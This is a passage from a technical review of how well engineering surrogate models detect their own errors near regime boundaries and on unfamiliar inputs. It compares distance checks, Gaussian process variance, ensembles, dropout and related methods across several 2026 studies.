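$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the test cases correctly placed above the threshold, $FP$ those wrongly placed above it and $FN$ those wrongly placed below it. Every method had the same number of simulations, and Betti and colleagues repeated each comparison from 50 or 200 different starting sets.

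| Simulation | Inputs | Simulations: initial and total | Straddle rule | Sampling along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc rolling between two dips | 3 | 20, 250 | Never reached 0.97 | Reached 0.97 |
| Two genes that suppress each other | 4 | 30, 250 | Never reached 0.95 | Reached 0.99 from some starting sets |
| Water released by a breaking dam | 4 | 30, 200 | Did not reach an acceptable accuracy | Most accurate of the methods tested |

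The total is therefore a lower limit for the straddle rule, because 250 simulations were not enough for it to reach 0.97 on the disc or 0.95 on the genes. The rule performed well on the disc with few runs and fell behind only when the target score was high. The advantage over the regression model comes mainly from treating the problem as classification, since other classifiers with well-spread samples did about as well on the disc. Moving along the boundary mattered more with four or more inputs or with strongly curved boundaries.

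A classifier can have a high $F_1$ score and still miss part of the boundary. On artificial two-input problems, Betti and colleagues also measured the largest distance between the true and estimated boundaries. When the boundary was more curved, classifiers that sampled only the most uncertain inputs did worse by this measure than random sampling, because they missed whole stretches of it. For the most curved boundary, random sampling was the best method in the early stages, so engineers who expect a complicated boundary may benefit from a larger initial set of runs.

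The method refines only the parts of the boundary that its initial runs reveal. A wing can stall at a steep upward angle or a steep downward one. If none of the first 20 or 30 runs stalls at a downward angle, nothing in the method directs later runs there.

Even 250 simulations are a lot when each one takes days, but every run also provides training data for the surrogate on its side of the boundary, which may need further runs. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces with applications for cardiac electrophysiology* (2018) uses a classifier to find the boundary in a simulation of heart cells, then fits a Gaussian process to the output and adaptively chooses more runs to improve that fit. This worked better than choosing runs at random, but the improvement slowed after about 400 runs.

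## Does being close to the training data make a prediction safe?

A surrogate learns only from its training cases, so one check is to measure how far a new input lies from them and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold. This takes very little compute and catches inputs unlike any in the training data. But it passes an input between two close training cases even when a regime boundary runs between them, and it flags many inputs that the surrogate predicts well. In a November 2026 study, five surrogates had average errors of 58% to 204% on four unfamiliar sets of car simulations, and distance was a poor predictor of which set would have the largest errors.

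### Measuring the distance

Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, use a distance between airfoil shapes. They scale every airfoil to the same front-to-back length and take the root mean square difference between two outlines, which gives a distance $d(G,q)$ between a new shape $G$ and a training shape $q$. The score of the new shape is

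$$d_5^*(G) = \frac{1}{P_{99}}\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{q\in N_5(G)} d(G,q),$$

where $N_5(G)$ contains the five nearest training shapes. To find $P_{99}$, they compute the same five-neighbour average for every training shape, leaving that shape out of its own neighbours, and take the value that 99% of the averages fall below. A score above 1 therefore means that the new shape is more isolated than 99% of the training shapes.

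The threshold depends on how closely spaced the training examples are. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) describes two public sets of car simulations, one with 8,121 shapes based on three cars and one with 1,994 shapes based on two. A random split puts variants of the same car in both the training and test sets. In the larger set, even the most different training and test cars have nearly the same proportions. The test score on such a split therefore measures error only close to the training data. PhysicsX, which sells surrogates of this kind, instead keeps all variants of a basic car on one side of the split.

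A distance also reflects only the inputs used to compute it. For whole wings, Lei and colleagues compare seven cross-sections but leave out the wing's twist, so a wing with ordinary sections and an extreme twist would count as close to the training data. Their airfoil distance leaves out the flight conditions, which does no harm in their main benchmark because those conditions lie inside the training range. But they also designed airfoils for a Mars drone at a Reynolds number of 20,000, although the lowest in the training data was 2.2 million. For one candidate, the surrogate predicted negative drag, which would mean that the air pulls the drone forward.

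A distance that includes flight conditions must weight changes in speed against changes in shape. The training data span Mach 0.10 to 0.85, so a step of Mach 0.01 is about 1% of the range and would barely affect the distance if each input is scaled by its range. But in the earlier example of a moving shock, the same step moved the shock by 4% of the airfoil's length.

### Why optimisers leave the training data

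Lei and colleagues collected 3,405 airfoils that optimisers had tried while searching for better designs. Of these, 99.6% scored above 1, and the median score was 6.90, compared with 0.24 for the training shapes. The training shapes were all supercritical airfoils, which have a flattened top that weakens the shock. When the optimiser changed the cross-sections of wings, 99.8% of the wings scored above 1, with a median of 1.57. When it changed the wing's outline as seen from above, 89.0% did, with a median of 3.82.

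The optimisers had changed features that hardly vary in the training data. Three patterns of variation account for 92.7% of the variance among the training shapes but only 27.2% of the variance among the optimisers' shapes. Engineers usually build a training set by varying known good designs, whereas an optimiser tries whatever its search rule produces. Differential evolution, the method in Lei and colleagues' own design tasks, makes a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two existing designs to a third:

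$$x_{\text{new}} = x_a + F\,(x_b - x_c).$$

If a shape parameter runs from 0 to 1 in the training data, then $x_a = 0.9$, $x_b = 0.8$, $x_c = 0.2$ and $F = 0.5$ give $x_a + F(x_b - x_c) = 1.2$, which is outside the range although all three parents are inside it. In one search that started from a standard test airfoil, the best designs scored above 1, and some candidates along the way lay much further out. The reference solver evaluated every candidate in that search, so the surrogate's errors did not misdirect it.

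Using a surrogate to choose the best candidate also introduces selection bias. If 32 candidates have the same true drag and the surrogate's errors are random, the one with the lowest predicted drag will look better than it is by about two standard deviations of the error, on average. If errors grow with distance from the training data, this bias favours distant candidates.

Staying close to the training data can keep a surrogate's predictions accurate but make a search miss better designs. In one of Lei and colleagues' tasks, a search guided only by the surrogate settled on supercritical airfoils much like those in the training data. The predicted drag of the candidates they reviewed was wrong by only about 3 counts on average (a count is 0.0001 of drag coefficient). But the final designs had 14 counts more drag than those from a search in which a solver corrected every prediction.

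A check that flags 99.6% of candidates doesn't help choose which ones to simulate unless higher scores also mean larger errors. Lei and colleagues do not report a correlation between score and error. The surrogate's predictions did get worse as they stretched one airfoil step by step into a thick ellipse, but this tests only one sequence of shapes. Over the whole benchmark, 95% of the predicted lift coefficients were within 0.056 of the solver's value. That is 7% of the 0.824 lift coefficient required in one of their design tasks, so many flagged predictions would be good enough for an early comparison of designs.

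### Close to the data and wrong

The stalling wing from the previous section has simulations at 8°, 10°, 12° and 14° and stalls somewhere between 10° and 12°. Because there are only four runs, the score here uses the two nearest neighbours instead of five. The leave-one-out averages are 3°, 2°, 2° and 3°, so the threshold is about 3°. Any angle between 8° and 14° is on average 1° from its two nearest runs, which gives a score of 0.33. The check therefore rates predictions between 10° and 12° as safe as those in the other two intervals, even though the stall occurs there.

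| Angle | Score | Verdict | Predicted lift | True lift, if the stall is at 10.1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.33 | Flagged | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 9° | 0.33 | Passed | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| 10.5° | 0.33 | Passed | 1.11 | 0.80 |

The check flags a prediction that is 17% too low and passes one that is 39% too high. Adding runs does not change the scores, because halving the spacing between runs halves both the distances and the threshold. The score uses only the inputs, so it leaves out the most useful warning in the data, the difference in lift between the two nearest runs (1.2 and 0.8). Finding the boundary requires simulations near it, chosen by methods such as sampling along the boundary.

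Real surrogates make this kind of mistake. The ONERA baseline missed the shock at Mach 0.82 even though its training data included eight other angles of attack at the same speed and air pressure.

### Stress tests of 750 neural operators

Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, tested how much errors grow when inputs leave the training range. The test covered three kinds of network: the Fourier neural operator, a DeepONet, and a convolutional neural operator, which slides small filters over the field at several scales. Shikhman trained 50 copies of each on each of five equations, 750 models in all, and then changed one aspect of the problem at a time without retraining. The degradation factor of a model is

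$$D = \frac{E_{\text{stress}}}{E_{\text{base}}},$$

where $E_{\text{base}}$ is its relative L2 error on familiar cases and $E_{\text{stress}}$ is its worst error over the changed settings. A factor of 1 means that the change did no harm. The table gives averages over the 50 copies.

| Equation and change | Fourier | DeepONet | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation, different grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
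| Poisson equation, small disturbances in the input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Option prices (Black–Scholes), new kinds of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Waves (nonlinear Schrödinger), stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes), lower viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes), predicting further ahead | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Chaotic waves (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky), predicting further ahead | 1.6 | 0.89 | 1.3 |

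These factors depend heavily on the model, which an input's distance from the training data does not take into account. The same change of grid multiplied one network's error by 18 and left another's almost unchanged. Even identical networks had different factors when they started training from different random values. For the convolutional networks tested on new payoffs, the factor had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 7.8.

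The size of the change in input was also a poor guide to how much the error grew. Small disturbances raised the Fourier network's error elevenfold on the Poisson equation, while viscosities below the training range raised the error in fluid flow by no more than 6% on average.

Accuracy on familiar cases did not predict robustness either. The Fourier network had the lowest error on familiar cases for all five equations, but on the Poisson equation it degraded the most under every change. The convolutional network, the least accurate on familiar Poisson cases, hardly degraded at all. On option prices, DeepONet was the least accurate on familiar cases but the least affected by new payoffs and higher volatility. An engineer needs to know the error itself as well as the factor by which it grew, because a model whose error rises from 1% to 18% would end up about as accurate as one whose error rises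 from 17% to 18%.

Predicting further ahead hurt all three networks on fluid flow, because each step starts from the network's previous output. If one step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the network magnifies differences between its inputs by at most a factor $L$, then after $m$ steps

$$\text{error} \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{m-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $L = 1.1$, the limit on the error after 20 steps is 5.7%. A distance check on the starting state would miss this error growth because the inputs drift away from the training data only in later steps.

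Unfamiliar surroundings also cause errors in aerodynamics. According to *AeroZoo*, most of a surrogate's error on an unseen enclosure or arrangement of boundaries comes from failing to generalise.

### Unseen frequencies

When inputs are whole functions, frequency often describes how unfamiliar they are better than distance does. *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* tests a Fourier neural operator trained to predict the final wave in a material from the starting wave and the wave speed at each point. Its relative L2 error was 0.199 on inputs from the training distribution. The error rose to 1.356, worse than predicting zero everywhere, when the starting waves contained higher frequencies than any in training. It fell to 0.059 when the wave speed varied across the material with a different degree of smoothness than in training, although these inputs were also outside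 the training distribution.

Retaining more frequencies in the network slightly increased the error on unseen frequencies, from 1.298 with 8 retained frequencies to 1.467 with 32. The training data did not constrain the additional weights at those frequencies. A DeepONet lost accuracy more gradually, although its errors were higher on inputs like those in the training data.

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, tried to predict the error of each new input from its frequencies. They used the Poisson equation, which has an unusually simple solution. Each wave in the load $f$ has a known number $\lambda_i$, and the exact solution is the load with each wave divided by its $\lambda_i$. Their surrogate learns a function $h$ that stands in for this division, so the squared error in the slope of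 the solution is exactly

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_i} - h(\lambda_i)\right)^2 |f_i|^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the amount of wave $i$ in the load. The bracket is the surrogate's mistake at one frequency, and $|f_i|^2$ sets how much that mistake counts for a particular load.

The model was trained on frequencies up to 12. On familiar loads, the predicted error had a correlation of 0.98 with the true error. In that test the prediction was the size of the load times a constant, so the result shows only that larger loads gave larger errors. When frequencies up to 28 were added, the correlation between the error and the size of the familiar part of the load dropped to 0.314, while the size of the unfamiliar part had a correlation of 0.940 with the error. A cruder measure, the average frequency of the familiar part, had a correlation close to zero.

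When the frequencies stayed within the training range and only their proportions changed, a prediction that weighted each frequency's mistake had a correlation of 1.000. This follows from the algebra, because the prediction for such loads is the formula above. Computing it requires every $1/\lambda_i$, and anyone who has those can solve the equation without a surrogate.

The 0.940 is more useful because measuring the unfamiliar part of an input requires knowing only the range of frequencies in the training data. The result may not carry over to flows with shocks. A frequency check would not flag the sine wave that develops into a shock under the Burgers equation, because that input contains a single low frequency and the sharp feature appears only in the output.

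### Transfer between car datasets

*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) measured distance and error for five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of one family of cars. The surrogates were applied without further training to four other datasets. Two contain ordinary cars, and the other two, WindsorML and AhmedML, contain simplified blocks that engineers use as test shapes. The distance to the nearest training car is an average gap between points on the two surfaces, as a fraction of body length. The table gives the median distance and the average relative L2 error in surface pressure.

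| Test shapes | Distance | Transolver | GeoTransolver | DoMINO | X-MeshGraphNet | GINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cars from the training family | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| DrivAerNet++ | 0.020 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| SHIFT-SUV | 0.022 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| WindsorML | 0.034 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| AhmedML | 0.036 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 2.04 | 1.04 |

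The surrogates had far smaller errors on the family they were trained on than on the four new datasets, but among those four, distance from the training data predicted error poorly. Four of the five surrogates had larger errors on DrivAerNet++, the nearest dataset, than on WindsorML, which is farther away. The rank correlation between distance and error averages 0.24 and ranges from −0.4 for GeoTransolver to 0.6 for DoMINO. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only four datasets.

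The distance is also coarse, because Nerrise and colleagues compare 1,024 points scattered over each surface. If a car's surface area is about 1.6 squared body lengths, two separate sets of points scattered over the same car would be about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1.6/1024} \approx 0.02$ apart. So the distances of 0.018 to 0.022 in the table may mostly reflect the scatter of the points, and a finer measure might separate the ordinary cars better.

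A better measure of shape would still miss differences in the simulations. The training cars come from detailed simulations at 38.9 m/s that follow the larger turbulent eddies. The DrivAerNet++ results come from simulations at 30 m/s that average the turbulence out. Nerrise and colleagues capture this in a bound on how much a surrogate's average error $R$ can change between two datasets:

$$|R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}| \le L_G\,T + \delta_{\text{phys}}.$$

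Here $T$ is the average distance between the shapes in the two datasets, and $L_G$ is the fastest rate at which the error on the new dataset can change with shape. The last term, $\delta_{\text{phys}}$, is the largest change in error for the same shape when the simulation method or the flow conditions change. Covering more shapes reduces $T$ but not $\delta_{\text{phys}}$. A tiny change in shape across a regime boundary can change the error abruptly, which makes $L_G$ very large and the bound useless even when $T$ is small. PhysicsX also found that new designs and new simulation software both reduce accuracy, but its datasets differ in both, so it could not cleanly separate the two effects.

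Training on a few simulations of the new cars greatly reduces the error. After further training on ten DrivAerNet++ simulations, Transolver's error on that dataset fell from 1.02 to 0.197. The same network trained on those ten alone reached 0.215, so the 436 earlier simulations contributed little. Nerrise and colleagues repeated this comparison for pressure, friction and drag with all five surrogates. Earlier training helped in 9 of 15 comparisons on DrivAerNet++, 5 on SHIFT-SUV, 5 on AhmedML and 4 on WindsorML. It helped most often on the nearest dataset, but no more often on the second nearest than on AhmedML, the most distant.

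The further training also raised Transolver's error on its original family of cars from 0.042 to 0.350. A distance check that still counted those cars as training data would accept similar new cars, even though the surrogate now predicted them much less accurately. Mixing selected original simulations into the further training kept the error down to 0.096. After any further training, engineers therefore need to retest the surrogate on its original cases before treating them as familiar.

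## Does the model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

Many surrogates return an uncertainty with each prediction. A Gaussian process calculates it from a formula, while neural networks usually estimate it from how much the predictions of several networks, or of randomly altered copies of one network, differ. These estimates pick out many bad predictions. In a 2026 study of chemistry surrogates, flagging less than 20% of the predictions from the better designs caught more than 80% of their worst errors. But a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives the same variance whether or not the output jumps between two simulation runs, and networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

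### Why a jump leaves the variance unchanged

Besides the covariance function $c$ described earlier, often called the kernel, a Gaussian process has a prior mean $m$, the value it predicts far from any data. After some runs with outputs $y$, its prediction and variance at a new input $x_*$ are

$$\mu(x_*) = m + c_*^{T} C^{-1}(y-m), \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = c(x_*,x_*) - c_*^{T} C^{-1} c_*,$$

where $C$ contains the covariances between the runs, and $c_*$ those between each run and the new input. The variance starts at $c(x_*,x_*)$, its value before any runs, and the runs lower it by an amount that depends on where they lie. As *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) points out, the outputs $y$ appear in the prediction but not in the variance. Engineers can therefore work out how much a planned run will lower the variance before they have its result.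 Betti and colleagues describe how rules for choosing simulations use this to pick a whole batch at once.

Take two runs at inputs 0.1 apart, a prior mean of 0.5 and the common covariance from earlier, called the squared-exponential kernel. Written as $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, it has a length-scale $\ell$, here 0.1, and the variance before any runs is 1. The runs have a covariance of $e^{-1/2}$ with each other and $e^{-1/8}$ with the midpoint between them, so the variance at the midpoint is

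$$1 - \frac{2e^{-1/4}}{1+e^{-1/2}} = 0.030,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.17. The table compares two runs on a flat function with two runs on either side of a step.

| Outputs of the two runs | Prediction at the midpoint | Standard deviation | True value | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 or 1 | 2.9 |

In the second case, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.84, which excludes both values the true function could have there.

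More runs can make this worse. Suppose engineers add one more run on each side, 0.1 further out, and get 0 and 1 again. The prediction at the midpoint stays at 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.10, so the same error is now five standard deviations. The new runs contain no information about where the step is. They lower the variance because the squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, assumes an extremely smooth function, whose values in one place largely determine its values everywhere else. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) proves that with this kernel the variance shrinks even inside large gaps between runs, and that refitting the kernel's settings does not fix this. Matérn kernels, which assume less smoothness, give larger variances.

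With any fixed kernel, the variance is in effect a distance check like those in the previous section. *GP-Recipe* (2025), which interpolates a function with abrupt changes, says a plain distance measure might work as well with less computation. It suggests scaling the variance by the local slope of the data, which would raise it between runs whose outputs differ sharply.

### What refitting the kernel changes

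Engineers usually refit the kernel by maximum likelihood or cross-validation when new results arrive, so the outputs then do affect the variance. In the two-run example, with the prior variance held at 1 and outputs of 0 and 1, the likelihood is highest when the length-scale is so short that the runs are uncorrelated. The standard deviation at the midpoint then rises from 0.17 to 1. With outputs of 0 and 0, the likelihood is highest at an infinite length-scale, and the standard deviation falls to zero.

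Two runs are too few for a sensible fit, but the same thing happens in a milder form with ten. Suppose the first five of ten evenly spaced runs give 0 and the last five give 1, and the kernel is the rougher $e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$, again with a prior variance of 1 and a prior mean of 0.5. The likelihood is highest when neighbouring runs have a correlation of 0.94. Midway between neighbours, the standard deviation is 0.17 in all nine gaps, but the error is 0.5 in the gap that contains the step and almost exactly zero in the other eight.

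The change is global because one length-scale applies to the whole input range. The fitted length-scale can reflect that the function is rougher than expected somewhere, but it can't show which gap between runs contains the roughness. According to *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026), a length-scale that is too short makes the prediction return quickly towards the prior mean between runs and makes the variance too large.

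Building the jump into the kernel makes a Gaussian process's uncertainty rise near it. *Kriging via variably scaled kernels* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to a wavy function that drops by 3 at $x = 0.5$. With an ordinary kernel, the variance does not single out the drop. When the kernel treats points on opposite sides of 0.5 as further apart than they are, the variance rises sharply around the drop. But this requires knowing where the jump is, and engineers who know that could fit the two sides separately.

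### Deep ensembles and shared errors

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that engineers train separately on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts $f_m$ for a case, the ensemble's prediction is the mean $\bar f$, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation $s$ of the members' predictions. For a true value $y$,

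$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + s^2.$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual members, and $(\bar f - y)^2$ is the squared error of the ensemble. The spread $s^2$ is the difference between them, so it measures how much error the averaging removed. The remaining error can be of any size for any given spread.

In the earlier example of a step that lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, every ensemble member may learn the ramp that minimises the squared error. They then all predict 0.5 in the middle, so the spread is zero while the error is 0.5. If each member instead draws a sharp step at a random position in the interval, about half predict 0 in the middle and half predict 1, and the spread of 0.5 matches the error. The members share their data, design and loss, which all push them towards the same average, so a smeared prediction and a low stated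 uncertainty can have the same cause.

In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 neural operators to separate the sources of variation between networks. They varied the random starting weights, the sample of training cases and the points at which the networks saw the outputs. The starting weights often accounted for the largest part of the variation in average error, but ensembles that varied only the starting weights could still understate the uncertainty, especially for individual predictions. They treat errors from incomplete training, or from a network too simple for the problem, as biases separate from this variation. They also found that ensembles can describe the average error over many cases accurately and still give unreliable error estimates for a particular case, although an engineer checking one design needs a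 reliable estimate for that case.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can help reveal errors near regime boundaries. *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) describes a surrogate for a device that produces tiny droplets in one of several regimes. The ensemble's members disagreed most near the boundaries between regimes, and placing new simulations there reduced the disagreement and the error. In one test case, however, the members agreed on a prediction that was 16.58% off.

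### Dropout, evidential networks and learned error predictors

Training five or ten networks takes five or ten times as much computation as training one, but dropout sampling needs only one. Dropout randomly switches off a small share of the network's units at each training step. Engineers leave it on when they use the network, run the same case 20 to 50 times and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. The spread depends heavily on the share of units switched off. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports that intervals meant to contain 90% of true values contained 18% when dropout switched off 1% of the units and 43% when it switched off 20%, while the network's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.1%. In the same tests, ensembles reached 52% with two members and 72% with seven. A newer version, concrete dropout, learns the share for each layer during training.

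An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single run. Instead of one predicted value, it returns four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe a range of possible means and variances. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the uncertainty about it is

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $\nu$ and $\alpha$ act as counts of the evidence for the prediction. The training loss includes a penalty that grows when the network returns high evidence for a wrong prediction. This penalty depends only on errors on the training cases, so it does not grow when a network matches the cases on either side of a jump but wrongly blends between them.

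A learned error predictor can detect errors that the surrogates share. After training the surrogate, engineers run it on simulations left out of its training, record the size of the error in each, and train a second model to predict that size from the input. If one of those simulations falls on the midpoint in the two-run example, the error of 0.5 appears in the data and the second model can predict large errors nearby, even if all the surrogates agree there. The method needs its own simulations, however, and the second model has little to learn from if none of them falls near the boundary.

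### Intervals that are too narrow

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA compared three ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. They trained networks on 3,252 fastbacks (cars with sloping rears) to predict surface pressure and friction. The first method ends the network in a Gaussian process that compares cases by the network's internal description of them, the second uses concrete dropout with 20 passes, and the third uses an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the results on 100 new fastbacks, and the AUROC for using each car's average uncertainty to tell fastbacks from cars with two other body styles.

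| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Rank correlation of uncertainty with error | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process layer | 90% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Concrete dropout | 51% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 68% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The correlations compare points on the same car. All three methods usually put more uncertainty where the errors are larger, such as along the rear edge of the roof. An engineer could use the dropout and ensemble maps to decide which parts of a prediction to distrust, even though the intervals are about three to four times too narrow. Multiplying the uncertainties by a factor fitted on 100 other fastbacks brought the coverage of all three methods close to 95%.

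The Gaussian process layer's good coverage comes mostly from a learned error predictor. The layer's uncertainty combines a distance-based variance with the output of a small network that estimates the size of the remaining errors. The distance-based part has a standard deviation only about a tenth of the total, so it contributes about 1% of the variance.

On unfamiliar cars, the uncertainty grew less than the error. From fastbacks to estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% and its spread by 11%, while the Gaussian process layer's error rose by 24% and its uncertainty by 4%. Tangsali and colleagues also tested airfoils at angles of attack up to about 2.5° outside the training range. After they rescaled the uncertainties to match the errors inside the range, errors outside it were 4.7 times as large as the Gaussian process layer predicted and 2.0 times as large as dropout predicted.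 A single correction factor cannot fix this, because it raises the uncertainty of familiar and unfamiliar cases by the same proportion.

Estimating the uncertainty of a total such as drag also requires combining the errors at different points. The members of an ensemble tend to differ in the same direction over large areas, so treating these errors as independent understates the uncertainty, because most of them then cancel in the sum. When Tangsali and colleagues calculated drag separately for each member, the spread was 15 to 22 times as large as under the assumption of independence. They still found the link between drag uncertainty and drag error too inconsistent to rank the methods by it.

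The clearest example of ensemble members making similar but wrong predictions comes from a crash simulation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, varying only the thickness of the beam's two parts. The test quantity was the movement of one point on the front face, which peaks at about 180 mm. The ensemble's uncertainty bands should have contained about 95% of the true values over time, but they contained an average of 42% across five test runs.

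On two of the runs, the coverage was 5% and 6%. Nine of the ten networks had the same bias and agreed almost perfectly, with bands 2.4 to 3.7 mm wide. On the other three runs, the tenth network, which had trained badly and had more than twice the error of the others, widened the bands to 10 or 11 mm and raised the coverage to between 65% and 67%.

The concrete dropout bands contained every true value in all five runs and averaged 13.75 mm wide. Dropout's average error was 4.50%, against 2.89% for the ensemble. Band width was a poor guide to which runs had larger errors, since it varied only from 12.6 to 15.3 mm and its rank correlation with error was 0.2. The comparison covers five runs and a single point, so it supports Chavare's warning about ensembles better than it supports a general preference for dropout.

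### Catching the worst errors in chemistry

To decide which predictions to send back to the solver, engineers need only an uncertainty estimate that ranks predictions well by their likely error. The width of the intervals matters less. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026) tested ensembles for this purpose in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*. Their surrogates predict the temperature and chemical composition of gas in space over 10,000 years, with up to 37 chemical species and 287 reactions. They compared four network designs on four data sets, with an ensemble of five networks in each case. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because abundances span up to 30 orders of magnitude, and they defined the worst 1% of each surrogate's errors as catastrophic.

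They then flagged the test predictions in order of the ensemble's spread, starting with the most uncertain. For the two fully connected networks, which map the starting state and a time directly to the final state, flagging less than 20% of the predictions caught more than 80% of the catastrophic errors on all four data sets. Flagging 20% at random would catch 20% of them. Even so, if a check catches 80% of the worst 1% of errors by flagging 20% of the predictions, only 1 flagged prediction in 25 has one of these errors, and a fifth of the errors go unflagged.

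The other two designs compress the state into a few numbers and move those forward in time. Their ensembles needed to flag a much larger share to catch as many errors. The correlation between spread and error was −0.02 to 0.43 for these designs, compared with 0.51 to 0.82 for the fully connected ones. In the most extreme case, an ensemble was wrong by a factor of about 80 on average, while its five members typically differed by about 2%.

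Janssen and colleagues attribute this to these designs' strong assumptions about how the chemistry evolves, which leave the members less room to differ. They also cite earlier work in which such a design smeared fast changes by averaging them over time. Their test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, so the results do not cover unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar flows at ICCS 2026

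*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computational science conference ICCS, tests how well a surrogate's uncertainty estimates detect unfamiliar inputs. The surrogate replaces a simulation of individual molecules inside a larger flow. One network, an autoencoder, compresses the velocity field, and a second predicts the next compressed state. They were trained on the swirling wake behind a cylinder and tested on a calmer part of the same wake, on steady flow between two plates, and on random noise. The table gives the AUROC for telling these inputs apart from familiar ones. The Laplace method estimates how far the weights in the last layer could change without making the fit much worse.

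| Method | Autoencoder: wake, plates, noise | Full surrogate: wake, plates, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54, 0.57, 0.72 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Evidential network | 0.62, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.99, 0.96, 1.00 |
| Dropout | 0.61, 0.55, 0.65 | Not tested |
| Laplace | 0.49, below 0.05, 0.68 | Not tested |

Once the second network was added, the ensemble fell from near-perfect detection to little better than chance on the wake and the plates. Ebert and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut of training all the second networks on the output of a single autoencoder. Most pairs in the ensemble were therefore mismatched and gave different predictions even on familiar inputs. The dropout result also depends on the dropout rate, which they set to only 0.1% to protect accuracy.

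The Gaussian process's perfect scores probably overstate how well it would work in practice, because Ebert and colleagues chose its length-scale by searching for the value that best separated familiar from unfamiliar data. An engineer could not do this for shifts that have not yet occurred. The scores also measure whether a method recognises unfamiliar inputs, and do not directly measure errors. The steady flow between plates is simpler than the wake, and Ebert and colleagues warn that a Gaussian process may flag such inputs even when the surrogate predicts them well.

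### PAGER

*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a second score alongside the model's uncertainty. The method trains a network to predict the output at $x$ from a known training input $r$, called the anchor, and the difference $x - r$. The spread of the predictions across different anchors serves as the uncertainty.

For the second score, they swap the roles. The new input $x$ becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict the outputs of training inputs, which are already known. The score is the largest mistake,

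$$\max_{r}\,\left|\,y_r - F([x,\,r-x])\,\right|,$$

where $F$ is the network and $y_r$ the true output at $r$. Unlike a Gaussian process's variance, this score depends on the known outputs. It can be high even when the spread is low, for example where neighbouring training cases have very different outputs. PAGER then sorts predictions into four levels of risk by combining the two scores.

One test function equals $x^2$ except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it is 20 lower. With one choice of training points, the network's uncertainty alone was low between 2.2 and 2.7, although its predictions there were well off. Thiagarajan and colleagues scored each method by the share of its "safe" predictions that were among the 20% with the largest errors, so random ratings would score about 20%. On this function, a learned error predictor called DEUP scored 6.2%, the anchored network's uncertainty alone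 6.0%, and the two versions of PAGER 5.6% and 4.8%. PAGER's advantage was clearer in false alarms. Among the predictions it rated risky, 1.3% to 2.7% were in the 20% with the smallest errors, compared with 8.9% for DEUP.

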